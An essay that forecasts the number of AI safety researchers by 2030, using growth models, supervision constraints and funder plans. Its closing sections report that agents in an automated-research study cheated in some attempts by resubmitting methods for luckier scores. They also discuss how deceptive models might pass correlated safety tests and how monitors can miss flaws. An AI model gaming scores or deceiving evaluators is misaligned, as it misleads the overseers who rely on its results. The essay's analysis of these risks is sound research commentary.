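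AI safety can grow faster than that by recruiting people who already supervise others, such as professors of machine learning and heads of security teams. A professor who takes up safety brings doctoral students along, and the group can start at once if its new topic is close to the old one. She might still misjudge which problems matter, as some newcomers to COVID-19 research did, so she would probably need to work with experienced safety researchers at first. But that would take much less of their time than training each of her students from the beginning.

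## How many AI safety researchers will there be by 2030?

If the number of technical AI safety researchers keeps growing as it did between McAleese's two counts, AI safety organisations will employ about 2,000 of them in 2030, up from 620 in 2025. These are full-time equivalents at organisations McAleese could find, so the whole field is larger. The 2030 figure could easily be 1,300 or 3,000. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research, so the number of people may be a poor guide to how much gets done.

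### How the 2022 forecast turned out

McAleese seems to have made the only forecast old enough to check. In 2022 he fitted a curve that rose by 28% a year, and his chart showed it reaching 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, but the conclusion of the same post gave the date as 2030. Growing from his count of 300 to 1,000 by 2030 would take only 16% a year. At 28% a year, the number would reach about 2,160 by then.

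The curve gave 484 researchers for 2025. His later count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, found 620 and put the error at 22%. (Another version of the count found 604, which makes the error 20%.)

The field seems to have grown faster than he forecast, but his curve also started too low. His forecast of 484 researchers in 2025, at 28% growth a year, implies about 230 in 2022, when he had counted 300. He needed a founding date for each organisation to draw the curve, so he probably left out the 80 or so people in his "other" row, who had no single employer. If he had started from 300, the same growth rate would have given 629 in 2025, almost exactly what he found.

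That match is partly luck, because McAleese was no longer counting the same organisations. With the longer 2025 list, he might have found as many as 400 researchers in 2022, and 28% annual growth would have turned those into about 840. It would be fairer to recount only the original organisations, which is possible from his figures for two large employers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He estimated that each had 10 researchers in 2022, and that by 2025 Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI had 15, a combined growth of about 31% a year. But these figures were guesses, and two AI companies in a boom may not be typical of the field.

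His forecast for organisations was clearly too low. He expected the number of technical organisations to rise from 20 to 40 in the seven years to 2029, but the 2025 list includes 30 founded in the previous three years.

### If growth stays steady

The simplest projection multiplies 620 by the same growth factor five times. The 10% annual departure rate in the table is an assumption.

| Growth | Technical staff in 2030 | Entrants needed in 2026 | Entrants needed in 2030 |
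|---|---|---|---|
| 107 more people each year | 1,150 | 170 | 210 |
| 16% a year | 1,300 | 160 | 290 |
| 21% a year | 1,600 | 190 | 410 |
| 27% a year | 2,050 | 230 | 600 |
| 40% a year | 3,300 | 310 | 1,190 |

The first row repeats the average yearly increase between the two counts, and the next three rates come from different readings of McAleese's data. The 40% rate is the upper end of one reader's guess at how fast capabilities research is growing.

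Fellowships already produce enough people for any of these growth rates, provided that enough of them meet employers' standards. Creating posts is harder. For the field to grow by 40% in 2030, employers would have to create about 950 posts that year, more than the entire technical list in 2025, and find supervisors for the new staff. A field that trains all its own supervisors would struggle to grow by much more than 30% a year, so growth of 40% would require many experienced people from outside. At 21%, employers could probably manage with the people they train themselves.

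The field may not keep growing at a constant rate, because large percentage increases are easier when a field is small. Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2025 it employed 50 technical researchers, or 8% of the list. An institute of that size would add only about 2.5% to a field of 2,000.

Errors in the starting number also grow with the projection. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, appears twice in the 2025 list, once with 10 people and once with 40. Removing the larger entry lowers the 2030 figure by about 130 people at 27% annual growth.

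The number of non-technical staff is even harder to project. McAleese found that a straight line fitted their growth well, but he also described the growth as roughly 30% a year, a rate that straight-line growth can't sustain. Organisations founded since 2022 added about 65 people a year. If that continues, the 489 non-technical staff of 2025 would grow to about 800 in 2030, while 30% a year would give about 1,800. Together with 2,050 technical staff, the total would be between 2,900 and 3,900.

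### A model that includes supervisors

Steady growth rates don't show what would make the field grow faster or slower. A slightly more detailed model can, if it separates seniors, who can supervise others, from juniors, who need supervision. It makes these assumptions:

- The field has 620 technical researchers at the end of 2025, a third of them senior.
- Each year 10% of seniors and 10% of juniors leave.
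- Each year a fifth of the remaining juniors become senior.
- Each senior can supervise two juniors, and employers hire until every senior has two.
- No seniors join from outside the field.
- There are 1,200 suitable junior candidates each year, roughly half of those who finish fellowships in 2026.
- Employers have enough money to fill every post they can supervise.

At the start there are 207 seniors and 413 juniors. After departures, 186 seniors and 372 juniors remain. Then 74 juniors become senior, which leaves 260 seniors and 298 juniors. The seniors have room for 521 juniors, so employers hire 223. The field ends 2026 with 781 people, 26% more than a year earlier. In general:

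N(next year) = N(now) × (1 − share who leave) × (1 + juniors per senior × share of juniors who become senior)

With the figures above, the growth factor is 0.9 × (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 1.26, and the field has about 1,970 people in 2030. I.e. the assumptions roughly reproduce the growth since 2022, but other combinations would too, so the fit doesn't confirm them. The model is more useful for changing one assumption at a time:

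| What changes | Technical staff in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,970 |
| 600 or 2,400 candidates a year instead of 1,200 | 1,970 |
| 5% or 15% leave each year instead of 10% | 2,580 or 1,480 |
| 25% or 15% of juniors become senior each year instead of 20% | 2,780 or 1,360 |
| 2.5 or 1.5 juniors per senior instead of 2 | 3,030 or 1,220 |
| 20 seniors join from outside each year | 2,470 |
| Donors and employers can pay for only 15% more posts a year | 1,250 |
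| The field starts with 1,240 people instead of 620 | 3,940 |

The starting number has the largest effect on the 2030 estimate, because doubling it doubles the estimate. An undercount of that size is possible, but it wouldn't change how fast the field grows.

Supervision affects growth more than any other input. Raising the number of juniors per senior by a quarter adds about 1,060 people by 2030. Hiring 20 seniors a year from outside adds 500, or five people for every senior hired, because each one supervises juniors who later become supervisors. Doubling the number of candidates adds nobody, because candidates would limit growth only if fewer than about 560 a year were good enough to hire. Employers who complain about applicants might think this is already the case.

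The model leaves out many factors. For example, employers don't immediately hire as many people as they can, some senior researchers dislike managing, and good new supervisors may take much longer than five years to train.

### What funders and employers plan

Prediction platforms don't seem to have a question about the size of the field, and no government or AI company seems to have published a target for safety staff in 2030. Funders have said much more about their plans. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

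| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Total | $490 million | $1.7 billion |

Some money may be counted twice, since funders sometimes give through one another. Even so, if each extra researcher cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the extra $1.2 billion would pay for 3,000 people, nearly three times McAleese's total for 2025. Money is therefore unlikely to limit growth in the next year or two.

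Much of this money won't pay for new researchers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says that Coefficient Giving's technical team made just over $150 million in grants in 2025, well under half of the funder's AI safety total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the funder encourages grantees to budget more for computing power and higher salaries, and some of the salary increases will go to existing staff. The OpenAI Foundation had two full-time staff to give away its $250 million, so some of the planned grants may arrive late.

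Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it is preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. It is also funding more recruitment, including $50 million over two years for Kairos, which supports university groups. Kairos says it has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. MATS, which trained 446 fellows in its first four years according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, now runs three cohorts a year. If supervision is the limit, these efforts will add more people by training managers and recruiting experienced staff than by mainly finding more students.

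Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI wouldn't say how many safety staff they had. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn and other public sources for Mint, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. All but xAI, which didn't respond, said the estimate was too low. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 for the company left out many people whose daily work is to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

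McAleese's two lists have only 105 people at the same companies. Glass.ai counted several months later and used a much wider definition that included security staff, temporary fellows and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. If somebody counts the whole field that way in 2030, the total could be several thousand even if growth has slowed, so a forecast is only useful if the person who checks it uses the same definition.

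### What could break the trend

A disaster caused by AI would probably attract many applicants, but the model suggests that experienced recruits would do more to increase the field's size. If 200 senior engineers and security specialists moved into AI safety in 2027 after a serious accident, employers could hire 400 more juniors that year, and the field would have about 3,170 people by 2030 instead of 1,970. This assumes that the newcomers could supervise safety work straight away and that employers could afford the extra staff. If the accident attracted only students, the 2030 figure would hardly change.

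Public alarm can grow without a disaster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that company chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the surge in attention after Coxon's resignation. If the attention lasts, experienced engineers may find it easier to tell their families and colleagues that they are moving into AI safety.

Laws could create jobs more reliably than alarm does, as they did for boat inspectors and car safety engineers. If a law required outside audits of advanced AI systems, and 20 companies each needed 15 auditors, it would create 300 jobs, about half the number of people on the technical list in 2025. At first many auditors would have to come from organisations such as METR and the AI Security Institute, so the total would rise only as those organisations replaced them. Companies might want more auditors too. 金融界 notes that AI companies may eventually have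 to slow product launches if there aren't enough researchers to evaluate new models in time.

Philanthropic funding could collapse because so much of it comes from one source. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 60% of the money the four funders expect to give in 2026, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that around $1 billion of the AI grants Coefficient Giving expects to make will come from one partner, Good Ventures. If Good Ventures lost its money or changed its priorities, many nonprofits would have to stop hiring. In the extreme case, if the whole field hired nobody after 2027 and people kept leaving at 10% a year, it would shrink to about 720 people by 2030. Losing Good Ventures would cause a smaller fall than this, because AI companies and governments pay their own staff.

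A pause in AI development could raise or lower the number of safety researchers. The four companies in Mint's article have more than 11,000 employees. If 5% of them moved to safety work during a pause, they would nearly double the technical list, and many would be experienced. But a long pause would cut the companies' income, and they might lay people off, including safety researchers. The outcome would depend on whether the rules for restarting development required safety work that only these researchers could do.

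### Would five times as many researchers do five times as much?

Even without AI tools, headcount is an imperfect measure of what a field can do. In his 2022 post, McAleese looked at how many people had published on the Alignment Forum in six months. About 80 had posted once, and the number with X posts was roughly 80 ÷ X^2.3, so about 16 had posted twice. He concluded that doubling the number of researchers would double the number of posts, but only by assuming that newcomers would be as productive, on average, as existing researchers.

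A reader of the post cited a more pessimistic rule called Price's law, under which half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of contributors. That is 20 people in a field of 400 and about 45 in a field of 2,000, so a field five times as large would have only a little over twice as many of these top contributors. Nobody seems to have tested which rule fits AI safety research, and neither accounts for AI agents that do research.

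### What automated researchers can already do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do one kind of safety research, which was finding ways to train a language model to misbehave less. Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying harmful requests.

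For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of published methods, which other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read one another's results and try again.

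The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's rate of honest behaviour from 40% of tests to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Agents had to do well on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods also worked on a test the agents never saw, in most simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

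For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems they tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change their results.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they tried about 150 methods per problem and reported the best, while the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero, at least partly because ideas that damaged the model's other abilities counted as zero. A researcher who could run the tests might have fixed those ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average for six researchers.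 The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

Cost is a stronger argument for automation. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent and $150 an hour for each researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. These figures leave out the cost of the chips and of the people who built and checked the tests. But if they are roughly right, a funder could get much more of this kind of research by paying for agents instead of staff.

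In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is closer to what companies would want from automated researchers. However, the agent was improving its score on the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, so its advantage may not carry over to other tests.

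Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from detected cheating. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed things that the agents missed too.

The study covers problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to open-ended research, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. The agents also relied heavily on human work. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique, and the agents did noticeably worse in a single trial without the survey of published methods.

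### Why human judgement may stay scarce

The results of some safety research can't be reliably checked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding whether a model that behaves well in experiments will also behave well when it has real power.

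Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

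Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a deceptive model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that lets any deceptive model through, it passes all ten at least 10% of the time. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, so ten reassuring papers from them may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

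In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think safety researchers can't always wait for this, because a wrong conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous model. There is already some evidence that tests miss serious problems. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company's pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour it later investigated.

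The argument is weaker for the kind of research Chen and colleagues automated, where people have checked the tests used to decide what works. The argument also doesn't show that people will always judge better than agents. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on judgement and breaking hard questions into easier ones, though they say neither approach is ready.

If judgement remains slow, it will limit how much automation helps. Suppose agents do 60% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, while the other 40%, which is judgement, takes as long as before. She then finishes a project in 46% of the time, so 2,000 researchers would do as much as about 4,350 do now. Even if the agents took no time, she could do at most 2.5 times as much as she does now. If judgement took up only 10% of the work, the limit would be ten times as much.

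Employers might then want fewer juniors and more people who can check the agents' work. If they stop hiring juniors after 2027 in the supervision model, the field has 720 people in 2030 instead of 1,970. It still has about 470 seniors instead of 660, because the juniors already in the field keep gaining experience. With good AI tools, those 720 people might do more research than 1,970 would have done without them. In the 2030s, though, few juniors would be left to replace the seniors who leave.
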